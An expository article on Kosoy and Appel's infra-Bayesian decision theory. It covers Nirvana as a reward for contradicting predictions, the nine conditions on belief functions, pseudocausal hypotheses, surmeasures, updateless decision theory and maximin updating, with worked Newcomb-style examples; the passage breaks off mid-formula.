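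The contradiction also differs from reward 1 forever afterwards because it removes the probability of the entire history, including the steps before the contradiction, so the losses from those steps drop out of the expectation too. In the earlier notation, a contradiction adds $p(1-u)$, where $u$ is the average total value, counted from the first step, of the histories it removes. This expression no longer has the factor $\gamma^t$, which matters for distant predictions. In the button example, an agent that is certain to contradict Omega at step 200 gets a value of 1 from the false prediction, so Murphy avoids that prediction and the agent accepts the arrangement.

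Improbable contradictions remain a problem, though repetition can help. In one of the post's examples, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Omega fills the second box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. Otherwise, it fills the box by mistake with a small probability, say 1%. Suppose the agent takes only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both when the second is full, the agent can contradict that prediction only in the 1% of rounds when Omega fills the box by mistake.

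If Omega repeats the false prediction for $n$ rounds, the agent's expected average loss is about 0.999 × 0.99$^n$. This is 0.99 after one round and 0.37 after 100. After 688 rounds it falls below 0.001, the loss of an agent that Omega predicts correctly and that collects $1,000,000 every time. Over enough rounds, Murphy does best to predict correctly in most of them. If Nirvana's reward were infinite, the 1% chance of reaching it would make a false prediction worse for Murphy even in the first round.

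A reader of the post noticed that it interprets missing probability in the opposite way to their own research, which takes the worst case over the possible explanations of the shortfall. The post's interpretation also has the opposite effect to treating missing probability as a chance of death. Suppose an environment's probabilities sum to 0.9, and every history it allows has a total value of 0.5. If the missing 0.1 is a chance of dying at the first step, with a death-state reward of 0, the agent's value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it is a chance of contradiction, the value is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. An agent choosing between this environment and one that gives 0.5 for certain would avoid the missing probability if it meant death and seek it if it meant contradiction.

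## What must a set of beliefs satisfy to give finite values when it contains Nirvana?

In 2020, Kosoy and Appel still gave Nirvana an infinite reward, and they listed nine conditions that an agent's beliefs must then meet. One of them alone keeps every value finite. The others ensure, among other things, that short and long plans get compatible values and that a best policy exists. Later versions replace Nirvana with a contradiction.

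### Beliefs as a function of the policy

So far, the agent's beliefs have been a set of environments, but two different sets can express the same beliefs. Suppose the agent chooses action 0 or 1. Environment X always returns observation 0, Y always returns observation 1, and Z returns whichever number the agent chose. An agent that thinks it is in X or Y can add Z to its set without changing its beliefs, because Z behaves like X if the agent chooses 0 and like Y if it chooses 1. Kosoy and Appel call Z a "chameleon" environment.

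A *belief function*, written $\Theta$, removes this redundancy by describing what the agent might experience under each policy. It assigns to each policy a set of a-measures over the histories that policy could lead to. For the policy "choose 0", that set contains "observation 0 for certain", "observation 1 for certain" and their mixtures, whether or not Z is on the list.

A belief function also covers *partial policies*, which leave the agent's action open after some histories. For example, a partial policy might specify one-boxing in the first round and leave the second undecided. Kosoy and Appel call a partial policy a *stub* if it specifies no actions after a finite number of steps. The a-measures for a stub cover histories only up to the point where it stops specifying actions, while those for a full policy cover infinite histories and any that end in Nirvana.

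One compares a full policy with a stub it extends by adding up the probabilities of all the ways a short history could continue. If "green light, then seeds" has probability 0.3 and "green light, then no seeds" has probability 0.2, then "green light" has probability 0.5. Kosoy and Appel call this a *projection*. It leaves the scale $\lambda$ and the constant $b$ of an a-measure unchanged.

### Why only the Nirvana-free members count

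Newcomb's problem is again an example, with the dollar amounts divided by 1,000,000 so that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Murphy may pick either environment or a mixture, and $q$ is the probability that Omega has predicted one-boxing. An agent that one-boxes gets a reward of 1 with probability $q$ and reaches Nirvana with probability $1-q$. The set $\Theta(\text{one-boxing})$ has a member for each $q$ from 0 to 1, but only the member with $q=1$ is *Nirvana-free*, meaning it gives probability zero to every history that ends in Nirvana. For two-boxing, only the member with $q=0$ is Nirvana-free.

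The value of a policy $\pi$ under a utility function $f$, which assigns each ordinary history a number between 0 and 1, is the lowest value over the whole set:

$$V_\Theta(\pi,f)=\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\,\in\,\Theta(\pi)}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

Now split the set into its Nirvana-free members, written $\Theta(\pi)\cap NF$, and the rest. Every member of the rest gives Nirvana some positive weight, so its value is infinite. Nothing can offset that infinity, because a-measures have no negative weights and $b$ is never below zero. The minimum over the whole set is the smaller of the two parts' minima, so

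$$V_\Theta(\pi,f)=\min\Big\{\min_{\Theta(\pi)\cap NF}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\big),\ \infty\Big\}=\min_{\Theta(\pi)\cap NF}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

In Newcomb's problem this leaves one member for each action. One-boxing is worth 1 and two-boxing 0.001, which match the earlier $1,000,000 and $1,000.

### A policy that always has a chance of Nirvana

The second minimum is finite only if at least one environment in the set gives the policy a finite value. Suppose the agent can also walk away without taking either box, but the theorist forgets to include this among Omega's possible predictions. Walking away then makes Omega's prediction false in both environments, so it has infinite value, as the private coin does. The maximin agent therefore walks away with nothing, although one-boxing would have earned it $1,000,000.

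Kosoy and Appel's first condition, *Nirvana-free nonemptiness*, excludes such cases. It requires $\Theta(\pi)\cap NF$ to have at least one member for every full or partial policy $\pi$. In the example, the theorist can meet this condition by adding a third environment in which Omega predicts that the agent will walk away. Walking away is then worth $0, and the other two values stay the same because one-boxing and two-boxing both lead to Nirvana in the new environment.

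For each policy, the set must contain at least one environment where following that policy never leads to Nirvana. Different policies can rely on different environments, so no single environment has to be free of Nirvana under every policy, and none of the three environments is.

Nirvana-free nonemptiness is also sufficient for finite values. A Nirvana-free member has a finite scale $\lambda$ and a finite constant $b$, and $f$ is at most 1, so the member's value is at most $\lambda+b$. A policy's value is therefore finite exactly when its set has a Nirvana-free member.

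### Five conditions on the sets themselves

The next five conditions mostly carry over requirements that Kosoy and Appel impose on sets of a-measures even without Nirvana.

- **Closure and convexity.** Each set is closed and convex, as a credal set is.
- **Nirvana-free upper completeness.** The Nirvana-free part of each set includes every Nirvana-free a-measure that could never lower the minimum, such as a copy of an existing member with a larger $b$.
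- **Bounded minimals.** A member is *minimal* if no other member makes it redundant in that way. The scales and constants of minimal members must stay below limits that are the same for all policies.
- **Normalisation.** If every history had utility 0, the lowest value of any policy would be 0, and if every history had utility 1, the highest would be 1.

One can usually normalise the values by shifting and rescaling them all in the same way. If the two extremes are 0.1 and 0.6, one subtracts 0.1 from every value and doubles the result, so a policy worth 0.35 becomes worth 0.5. This keeps the policies in the same order, whereas rescaling each policy's set separately could change it.

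### When Nirvana becomes inevitable

Beliefs about short plans also have to fit together with beliefs about full policies. The seventh condition, *consistency*, requires this in both directions.

The set for a stub, or unfinished policy, must consist of the projections of the sets for all the full policies that extend it, along with their mixtures and boundary points. If all the members are Nirvana-free, a stub is worth the same as its worst completion, because adding mixtures and boundary points doesn't change a minimum.

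Conversely, the set for a full policy must contain every a-measure whose projections all belong to the sets for the policy's stubs. Suppose environment $n$ gives reward 0 for the first $n$ steps and 1 on every step after that, and the agent's set includes one such environment for each $n$. Any finite run of zeros is then possible in some environment in the set. Consistency therefore requires the set to include an environment that gives reward 0 forever. This hardly changes the agent's guarantee, because environment $n$ has value $\gamma^n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows.

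Consistency alone can't prevent one problem with Nirvana. For example, an agent might have two levers and be in either a steady environment or an interrupted one. The right lever gives a reward of 0.2 per step in both environments, while the left lever gives 0.5 per step in the steady environment and 0 in the interrupted one. After 100 steps in the interrupted environment, the next observation is Nirvana whatever the agent does. The table counts only the rewards from the first 100 steps, with $\gamma=0.99$.

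| Lever | Steady environment | Interrupted environment | Lowest value, as a 100-step plan | Lowest value, as part of a full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | **0.32** |
| Always right | 0.13 | 0.13 | **0.13** | 0.13 |

A 100-step plan ends before Nirvana arrives, so Murphy can choose either environment and the left lever guarantees nothing. A full policy reaches Nirvana in the interrupted environment, so Murphy avoids that environment and the left lever guarantees 0.32. The agent would therefore pull the right lever if it planned 100 steps ahead and the left lever if it planned for its whole history, even though both calculations concern the same 100 steps.

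These beliefs satisfy consistency as long as the members with Nirvana stay in the sets. A history of 100 zeros followed by Nirvana projects onto a history of 100 zeros, so everything in the stub's set comes from a full policy. But only the members without Nirvana determine values, and once the others are removed, the stub's history of 100 zeros no longer comes from any full policy.

Kosoy and Appel therefore add an eighth condition, the *extreme-point condition*. A member of a set is *extreme* if it isn't a mixture of other members. The condition requires that, for every minimal, extreme, Nirvana-free member of a stub's set, some full policy extending the stub has a Nirvana-free member that projects onto that member. The 100 zeros fail this test. In their words, Nirvana "cannot become inevitable without already happening". If Nirvana is certain to come at step 101, the theorist might as well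 move it to step 1, where the interrupted environment drops out of both short plans and full policies.

The example would be acceptable if the agent could avoid Nirvana, say by pressing a button at step 101. A full policy that pulls the left lever for 100 steps and then presses the button would get 0 from those steps without reaching Nirvana. The 100-step plan doesn't specify whether the agent presses the button, so 0 would be its correct lowest value.

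The condition applies only to extreme members because a mixture may be legitimate even when no single policy supports it. Suppose that a light turns green with probability 0.9 if Omega predicts that the agent will press a button whatever colour it sees, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. For a stub that stops at the light, the set contains every probability of green from 0.1 to 0.9. No full policy leads to a probability of 0.5 without some chance of Nirvana, but 0.5 is still legitimate because it is a mixture of 0.1 and 0.9, each of which is supported by a full policy.

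### Changes of policy in the distant future

The ninth condition, *Hausdorff continuity*, limits how much the agent's beliefs can depend on what it would do far in the future. Kosoy and Appel define the distance between two policies as $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the first step at which they differ. With $\gamma=0.99$, two policies that agree until step 1,000 are about 0.00004 apart. The condition requires policies that are close to have Nirvana-free sets that are close in Hausdorff distance. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Before measuring it, Kosoy and Appel discard members with very large scales or constants, which upper completeness adds and which don't affect the minimum.

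A made-up game shows what can go wrong without this condition. Omega reads the agent's policy and then gives the same reward in every round. If the policy first defects at round $n$, the reward is $1-1/n$, and if it never defects, the reward is 0. Defecting first at round 10 gives a reward of 0.9, and at round 100 it gives 0.99. No policy is best, because defecting one round later always gives a higher reward, but never defecting gives 0.

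Policies that wait longer and longer before defecting get closer to the policy of never defecting. Their values approach 1, but the value of never defecting is 0, so the belief function is discontinuous at that policy.

A set of ordinary environments without Nirvana can't produce such a jump, because what happens up to step $t$ depends only on the agent's actions up to step $t$. The jump occurs because the Nirvana rule prevents Murphy from using some members of the set. The game can be written as a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction. The environment in which Omega predicts "never defects" gives a reward of 0. An agent that never defects can end up there, but one that defects at round 1,000 reaches Nirvana there, so Murphy can't use that environment to give it a low reward. Planning to defect at round 1,000 therefore rules out an environment that would have given no reward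 from the first round on.

Kosoy and Appel illustrate the limit with a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. They permit an Omega that fills the closed box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds. If the agent changes its plan for round 1,000,000, nothing changes before about round 999,900, and those late rounds have almost no weight. They forbid an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box in every future round. With that Omega, a plan to two-box only in round 1,000,000 leaves the box empty in round 1. Omega may still consider the agent's whole policy if the influence of distant rounds fades, for example if each later round has slightly less effect on the probability that the box is full.

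Unlike the defection game, the forbidden Omega has a best policy, so it fails for a different reason. An agent that always one-boxes should get $1,000,000 in every round, but no finite plan, or stub, can establish this. An agent that plans to one-box for the first 1,000 rounds might still two-box later, so the set for that stub includes a run of 1,000 empty boxes. Likewise, the set for every other stub includes a run of empty boxes as long as the stub. Consistency then requires the set for always one-boxing to include an endless run of empty boxes. This lowers the policy's guarantee to $0 a round, so the maximin agent takes both boxes for $1,000 a round.

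With the permitted Omega, a plan that covers a little over 100 rounds determines whether the first box is full. Kosoy and Appel describe the condition as saying that bounded commitments should be enough to find out how a policy-dependent environment behaves. They also use continuity to prove that the sets for stubs and the sets for full policies determine each other, so a theorist needs to specify only one of the two.

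### What the conditions guarantee

Kosoy and Appel use the word *hypothesis* only for a belief function that meets all nine conditions. They prove in Proposition 5 that every hypothesis has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function with values between 0 and 1. The discounted sum of rewards is such a function, because events from step $t$ onwards can change it by at most $\gamma^t$. The result also holds if the utility function varies continuously with the agent's policy.

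The main step of the proof is to show that a small change in a policy changes its value only slightly. Against a policy $\pi$, Murphy chooses a member of the set for $\pi$. By continuity, the set for a nearby policy has a member close to that one, so the nearby policy can't be worth much more than $\pi$. To show that it can't be worth much less, the proof uses a sequence of policies that approaches $\pi$, together with Murphy's choice against each. Since minimal members stay within common bounds, a subsequence of these choices converges. Continuity and closure place its limit in the set for $\pi$, so $\pi$ can't be worth more than the values that the sequence approaches.

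The rest of the proof relies on there being only finitely many actions and observations at each step. Every infinite sequence of policies then has a subsequence that converges, history by history, to a single policy. If the values of the sequence approach the supremum over all policies, the limit policy attains that supremum and is therefore optimal. The argument fails in the defection game because policies that wait longer and longer before defecting converge to never defecting, and the value drops from nearly 1 to 0 at the limit.

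By Proposition 4, two hypotheses give every policy the same value under every such utility function if and only if their Nirvana-free parts are identical. The "if" direction follows from the identity above, since values depend only on the Nirvana-free part. The "only if" direction depends on closure, convexity and upper completeness, which ensure that each Nirvana-free part already contains everything that could never lower its minimum. So if one hypothesis has a Nirvana-free member that the other lacks, some utility function gives that member a lower score than anything in the other's Nirvana-free part.

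A belief function for Newcomb's problem can be written without Nirvana by pairing one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. It has the same Nirvana-free part as the version with infinite rewards for false predictions. An agent would value its options the same way under either belief function, whatever its utility function.

Kosoy and Appel show that a theorist who starts with one Nirvana-free set of a-measures for each full policy can make four checks instead of checking all nine conditions: every set is nonempty, the minimal members of all the sets stay within common bounds, the sets vary continuously with the policy, and normalisation is possible. Normalisation fails only if the value is the same for all policies and utility functions. The theorist can then add the missing mixtures, boundary points and redundant members, and derive the sets for partial policies. This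 procedure shifts and rescales all the values in the same way, so the policies stay in the same order. For sets of ordinary environments that contain Nirvana, Kosoy and Appel identify continuity and the extreme-point condition as the difficult requirements.

### What a finite Nirvana would simplify

Several of the conditions treat Nirvana-free members separately only because Nirvana's reward is infinite. For instance, upper completeness has to exclude members with Nirvana, because projecting a complete set that includes them onto a shorter policy can leave gaps. Kosoy and Appel expect that if Nirvana gave a reward of 1 forever instead, they could drop most of these exceptions and combine hypotheses into a prior directly. With the infinite reward, combining hypotheses that contain Nirvana can break one of the conditions, so they have to remove Nirvana first and restore it afterwards. The restored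 hypothesis may differ from the original in the part that contains Nirvana, whereas with the finite reward, removing and restoring Nirvana would be exact inverses. Normalisation may not become simpler, because it was unclear to them which of two versions suits the finite reward better.

The finite version would make infinite values impossible, but the first condition would still be necessary. In the example where the theorist forgets that the agent can walk away, walking away would be worth 1 instead of infinity. One-boxing is also worth 1, so the agent would be indifferent between $1,000,000 and nothing. The values would also no longer depend only on the Nirvana-free members, because of the distant and improbable predictions discussed earlier.

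Kosoy and Appel now call the notation of their 2020 posts obsolete, and they think their account of belief functions has held up less well than the underlying theory of a-measures. When they published that account, Appel already expected the formalism to become much simpler and the basic results to survive.

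## Which prediction problems can Nirvana represent?

The nine conditions ensure that a hypothesis has finite values and a best policy, but not that a theorist can build it from ordinary environments plus Nirvana. That construction works only if the agent has some chance of proving a false prediction wrong, and in some problems a false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation the prediction is about. Kosoy and Appel's main example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

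### Transparent boxes and a perfect predictor

In their version, Omega puts $100 in a transparent box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise Omega leaves it empty. A second box always holds $1. The agent looks, then takes either the transparent box alone or both boxes.

A policy specifies an action for a full box and one for an empty box, so there are four deterministic policies. Suppose Omega always predicts correctly. An agent that would take only the transparent box when it is full gets $100, whatever it would have done with an empty one. An agent that would take both when the box is full always finds it empty. It then gets $1 if it takes both boxes and $0 if it takes only the empty one.

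The Nirvana construction makes four copies of the problem, each with one policy fixed as the prediction. In the table, "one, both" means taking one box if the transparent box is full and both if it is empty.

| Agent's policy | Predicted: one, one | Predicted: one, both | Predicted: both, one | Predicted: both, both | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, one | $100 | $100 | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
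| One, both | $100 | $100 | ∞ | $1 | **$1** |
| Both, one | ∞ | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| Both, both | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $1 | **$1** |

The "one, both" policy should be worth $100. But if Omega wrongly predicts "both, both", it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes as predicted. The agent gets $1 and never sees the full box, where its choice would contradict the prediction. Murphy can therefore choose this case without sending the agent to Nirvana, so the maximin agent is indifferent between "one, both" and always taking both.

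Now suppose Omega makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.01, filling a box it meant to leave empty or leaving empty a box it meant to fill. The "one, both" agent then sees a full box 1% of the time even if Omega wrongly expects it to take both. When it does, it takes only the full box and reaches Nirvana, so the false prediction has infinite value and Murphy avoids it. The policy is worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01, the highest of the four, while always taking both is worth $2. Murphy would still avoid the false prediction if the error rate were one in a billion, because any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value.

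One commenter took the failure with a perfect predictor as a sign that the trick only reproduces the theorist's assumptions, since the agent takes as many boxes as Omega expects it to. The table supports this for a predictor that never errs, but the claim is false at any positive error rate, where the agent strictly prefers to take one box when that box is full.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

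Kosoy and Appel sort hypotheses by how the agent's policy may influence what happens. A *causal* hypothesis is one that a set of ordinary environments could produce, each with its own scale and constant. Formally, the hypothesis has a set for each full or partial policy. Given any member of one of these sets, it must be possible to pick a member from each of the others so that they all agree under projection. Together, these members describe how a single environment responds to everything the agent might do. Causal hypotheses may contain Nirvana.

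A *pseudocausal* hypothesis is Nirvana-free and meets a different condition. Write $\operatorname{supp}(m)$ for the histories to which a measure $m$ gives weight, and $F_{NF}(\pi')$ for the Nirvana-free histories that policy $\pi'$ could produce. Then

$$(m,b)\in\Theta(\pi)\ \text{ and }\ \operatorname{supp}(m)\subseteq F_{NF}(\pi')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad (m,b)\in\Theta(\pi')$$

In words, if everything that might happen under one policy could also happen under another, the second policy's set must include that possibility too. What the agent would do in situations of probability zero can't matter.

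An *acausal* hypothesis is Nirvana-free and has to meet only the nine general conditions. Every pseudocausal hypothesis is therefore also acausal, but some acausal ones aren't pseudocausal.

Transparent boxes with a perfect predictor are an example of this. Without Nirvana, the set for "both, both" contains the outcome "box empty, agent takes both" with probability 1. The "one, both" policy could produce the same history, because the two policies differ only when the box is full. Pseudocausality would therefore add that outcome to the set for "one, both", bringing back the $1 that the theorist wanted to exclude. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the distribution for "both, both" also gives probability 0.01 to "box full, agent takes both". The "one, both" policy can't produce that history, so pseudocausality no longer requires the two sets to share anything.

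Kosoy and Appel prove that adding Nirvana can turn any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that removing Nirvana from any causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal one. Ordinary environments with an infinitely rewarding Nirvana can therefore represent exactly the pseudocausal problems.

### Where the standard puzzles fall

Ordinary Newcomb is pseudocausal because the agent always makes the choice Omega predicted. Counterfactual mugging is also pseudocausal because the coin gives the agent a 50% chance of facing the request.

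In *XOR blackmail*, a predictor that knows whether the agent's house has termites sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. If there is a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000, an agent that refuses gets the letter only when it has termites and loses $10,000 on average. An agent that pays gets the letter only when it has no termites, but loses $10,990 on average because paying doesn't prevent termites. If the predictor wrongly predicts payment, the refusing agent receives the letter 99% of the time and contradicts the prediction. If it wrongly predicts refusal, the paying agent receives the letter 1% of the time and contradicts the prediction. Both false predictions can lead to Nirvana, so the problem is pseudocausal and the agent refuses.

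In *Death in Damascus*, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo the next day, and waits there. The agent has to be in one of the two cities, so it always tests the prediction. Kosoy and Appel consider the version where the agent can pay for a coin toss that Death can't foresee. If surviving is worth 1 and the coin costs 0.1, buying the coin is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while picking a city directly is worth 0.

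According to Kosoy and Appel, perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent must leave $1 behind to find $100. *Parfit's hitchhiker* has the same structure. A driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town. If the driver wrongly predicts that the traveller won't pay, the traveller dies in the desert and never gets the chance to pay.

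A perfect predictor causes no problem if the agent instead accepts a loss in a bad situation to make that situation impossible. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people it expects to pay $1,000, and refusing would cost $5,000. If it wrongly expects the agent to pay, it makes the threat, the agent refuses, and Nirvana follows. Murphy must therefore predict correctly, so refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth −$1,000.

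Strictly speaking, this last problem fails the pseudocausality condition. A paying agent could also produce the history "no threat", so the condition would add that history to the paying agent's set. Because it is a better outcome, the set's minimum stays at −$1,000. The condition is stricter than a particular decision requires because it has to work for every possible utility function. The proof that accompanies *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* relies on a weaker condition: if the best policy could produce everything that might happen under some other policy, that other policy must be equally good. The blackmail problem meets this weaker condition, but the transparent-box problem with a perfect predictor still fails it.

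### How a finite reward narrows the class

If contradicting a prediction is worth only 1, Murphy may still choose a false prediction that the agent is unlikely to test, as the earlier threshold for finite Nirvana implies. Appel illustrated the problem with an agent that wakes after death before the Egyptian god Anubis, who judges it by predicting what it would do in some very improbable situation in the afterlife. If Anubis predicts wrongly, a monster probably devours the agent.

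Appel later gave an exact condition for hypotheses that consist of ordinary probability distributions. Suppose Omega predicts $\pi$ but the agent follows $\pi'$. For every pair of policies and every distribution $\mu$ in $\Theta(\pi)$, the condition is

$$\mu(\text{histories that }\pi'\text{ cannot produce})\;\ge\; x\cdot\inf_{\nu\in\Theta(\pi')} d_{TV}(\mu,\nu)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent contradicts the prediction. On the right, $d_{TV}$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions, so it measures how much the false prediction changes what happens. If the condition holds for some $x$ between 0 and 1, false predictions can't lower the value of any policy, provided that ordinary outcomes are worth at most $x$ and a contradiction is worth 1. Appel calls this condition *x-pseudocausality*.

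Suppose that in transparent boxes with a 1% error rate, Omega wrongly expects "both, both" from an agent that follows "one, both". The agent contradicts Omega with probability 0.01, and the distance between what happens and what should happen is 0.99, so $x$ can be at most 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. No other pair of policies sets a lower limit. To be safe for every utility function, a contradiction must therefore be worth at least 99 times as much as the best ordinary outcome. If ordinary outcomes can be worth as much as a contradiction ($x = 1$), the error rate would have to be 50%, and Omega would no longer be predicting anything. If the error rate is zero, no finite reward for a contradiction is large enough.

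### Two repairs for perfect predictors

Kosoy and Appel's first repair makes the agent explore. On each round, a coin flip has a small probability of making the agent do the opposite of what it intended. Omega takes the coin into account when it fills the box. The agent now reaches Nirvana whenever its *intention*, given the box it sees, differs from the one Omega predicted.

Suppose that the coin forces a slip 1% of the time, that the agent intends "one, both", and that Omega wrongly expects it to intend "both, both". In a normal round, the box is empty and nothing exposes the error. In a round with a slip, Omega expects the slip to make the agent take one box instead of both, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take one, but the slip makes it reach for both. This mismatch with Omega's prediction leads to Nirvana, so Murphy has to predict the intention correctly.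 Intending "one, both" is then worth $99, while intending to take both in either case is worth $1.99.

The slips change the problem slightly. An agent that intends to take one box when the box is full will see an empty box only during a slip. It earns one cent more if it also intends to take one box when the box is empty, because the slip makes it take both.

The second repair changes what counts as a limit and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. An agent may know that Omega's error rate is above 0 and at most 0.01, but not how small it is. If Omega expects the "one, both" agent to take both, the agent's value is infinite at every error rate in that range, but $1 at a rate of exactly 0. A set of beliefs has to be closed, so it must include the limiting case of a zero error rate, and Murphy chooses it. Kosoy and Appel describe the sequence of values as "infinity, infinity, infinity...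 1 dollar".

The problem comes from taking the limit while the false predictions are still in the set. Removing every member that contains Nirvana first leaves the set for "one, both" with only distributions in which the box is full with probability 1 − ε. In their limit, the box is certainly full, which gives the correct value of $100. But the resulting belief function still isn't pseudocausal, so no set of ordinary environments produces it.

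Kosoy and Appel therefore want to let Murphy use limits of Nirvana-free members, but stop him from reaching a Nirvana-free member through a sequence of members that contain Nirvana. They do this with a *surmeasure*, which pairs a measure with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. A history with positive weight must carry the label "possible", but a history with zero weight may carry it too. When a zero-weight history is labelled "possible", they write its weight as $0^+$ and treat it as an infinitesimal chance of infinite reward, which Murphy avoids just as he would avoid a 1% chance.

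They also need a notion of distance that takes account of the labels. For two a-measures with ordinary distance $d(m_1,m_2)$ between their measures, the new distance is

$$d_s=\max\big(d(m_1,m_2)+|b_1-b_2|,\ \gamma^{t}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the length of the shortest history ending in Nirvana that one of them labels possible and the other impossible. If their labels all agree, the second term is zero.

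Under the ordinary distance, the environments with error rates of 0.01, 0.001 and so on come arbitrarily close to the environment with no errors and no chance of Nirvana. Under the new distance, they always stay at least $\gamma^t$ away from it, which is 0.81 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and $t = 2$. They converge to a surmeasure in which the box is empty with probability 1 but a full box followed by Nirvana remains possible. Its value is infinite, like that of every member of the sequence. Kosoy and Appel prove that surmeasures are exactly what must be added to the ordinary measures so that every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another under the new distance has a limit.

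With surmeasures, a theorist can express any acausal hypothesis as a set of environments, some of which include an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana. This works only if Nirvana's reward is infinite, because a finite reward with probability zero adds nothing. Kosoy and Appel point out that a theorist who doesn't need a set of environments can work with the acausal hypothesis directly, without surmeasures.

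### The connection to updateless decision theory

In *updateless decision theory*, an agent chooses a policy before observing anything and follows it whatever it observes. It chooses the policy that looks best at that point, taking into account the policy's effect on anyone who predicts it. An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging, and when it sees that the transparent box is full, it takes only that box. The agent normally averages over its uncertainty. In a maximin version, it has a set $S$ of policy-dependent environments with no probabilities attached, and it chooses the policy with the highest minimum expected utility over $S$.

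Theorem 6 in Kosoy and Appel's account of belief functions states that a hypothesis $\Theta$ built from $S$ leads to the same choices:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{e\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\cdot e}[U]\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi}\ V_\Theta(\pi,U)$$

The left side is the set of policies that the maximin updateless agent considers best. Here $\pi\cdot e$ is the distribution over histories that policy $\pi$ produces in environment $e$. To build $\Theta$, the theorist collects these distributions for each policy, one for each environment in $S$, and sets each constant $b$ to zero. The theorist then completes the sets with the procedure from the previous section, which keeps the policies in the same order.

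The theorem requires a common limit on how much the distant future can matter. For any tolerance, there must be a step $n$ such that if two policies agree up to step $n$, the current behaviour they lead to differs by no more than that tolerance in *every* environment in $S$. A finite set meets this requirement if each of its members does, but an infinite set may not. For example, $S$ could contain one Omega for each $n$, which fills today's box according to what it expects the agent to do in round $n$. Each Omega looks only a fixed number of rounds ahead, but that number has no upper bound across the set.

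The theorem does not require the environments to predict accurately. They may contain noisy predictors or ignore the agent's policy altogether. If $S$ has a single member, the minimum is trivial and the agent reproduces ordinary updateless decision theory exactly. However, the theorem gives an acausal hypothesis, so turning it into a set of environments with Nirvana may still require surmeasures.

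The framework also assumes that the agent remembers its history, so Kosoy and Appel had not fitted the *absent-minded driver* problem into it. In this problem, a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't recall whether he has already passed the first.

### Statistics and logical causes

Kosoy and Appel call their survey of these puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because they give the agent the correct hypothesis from the start. They are more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

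A commenter objected that the theory accounts for the statistics of an environment but not its internal workings, because without special measures it handles only pseudocausal problems. A person facing the transparent boxes can reason that Omega runs a copy of their decision procedure, and that taking one box therefore logically causes the box to be full. The commenter expected real progress on the problem to require a theory of uncertainty about logical facts.

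Kosoy disagreed that the approach treats the environment as a black box. The structure of the hypotheses mirrors that of the puzzle, so the number of observations an agent needs should grow with the puzzle's complexity. An agent that learned by pure trial and error would need far more. Kosoy presented this as likely rather than proven.

The commenter accepted that the theory does more than count outcomes but still thought that its trouble with the transparent boxes pointed to a flaw. In the commenter's view, the theory looks for actions that do well across a probability distribution, when it should look for what logically makes the agent's program succeed. Kosoy partly agreed and attributed the problem to the requirement that beliefs be learnable, which rules out "a god-given system of logical relationships". The perfect predictor illustrates this limitation. If Omega wrongly expects an agent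 to take both boxes, the agent finds the transparent box empty in every round and takes both. It sees exactly what it would have seen if the prediction had been right, so it can never learn from experience that Omega was mistaken.

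## How does an agent learn when one outcome is infinitely good?

In the decision problems so far, the agent had the correct hypothesis from the start. An agent that has to learn must hold many hypotheses at once and needs a rule for revising its beliefs after each observation. An infinite reward complicates both tasks.

### Updating without forgetting

Suppose an agent is unsure whether it is in environment A or B. One observation has probability 0.5 in A and 0.01 in B. If it occurs, the agent chooses between two actions. Action X is worth 0.8 in A and 0 in B, while action Y is worth 0.2 in A and 1 in B. If the observation doesn't occur, the agent gets 0.6 in either environment.

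Before the agent observes anything, a plan to take X is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 in A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 in B. A plan to take Y is worth 0.4 in A and 0.604 in B. The worst case is 0.594 for X and 0.4 for Y, so the maximin agent plans to take X. The table shows what it would do after the observation under three update rules.

| Update rule | X in A | X in B | Y in A | Y in B | Choice |
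|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A and B separately | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | Y |
| Scale each by its likelihood | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Y |
| Scale each and add the value of excluded histories | 0.7 | 0.594 | 0.4 | 0.604 | **X** |

Conditioning each environment separately ignores that the observation was 50 times as probable in A as in B. Scaling by likelihood corrects this, and would be enough for an agent that averaged over A and B. Under maximin, however, multiplying B's values by 0.01 makes them so low that B determines the minimum for both actions, even though the observation is evidence against B. B looks bad only because the calculation leaves out the 0.594 it contributes from the case where the observation does not occur. Adding that amount back restores the original plan.

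An a-measure has room for both corrections. Aryal and colleagues write the rule as

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

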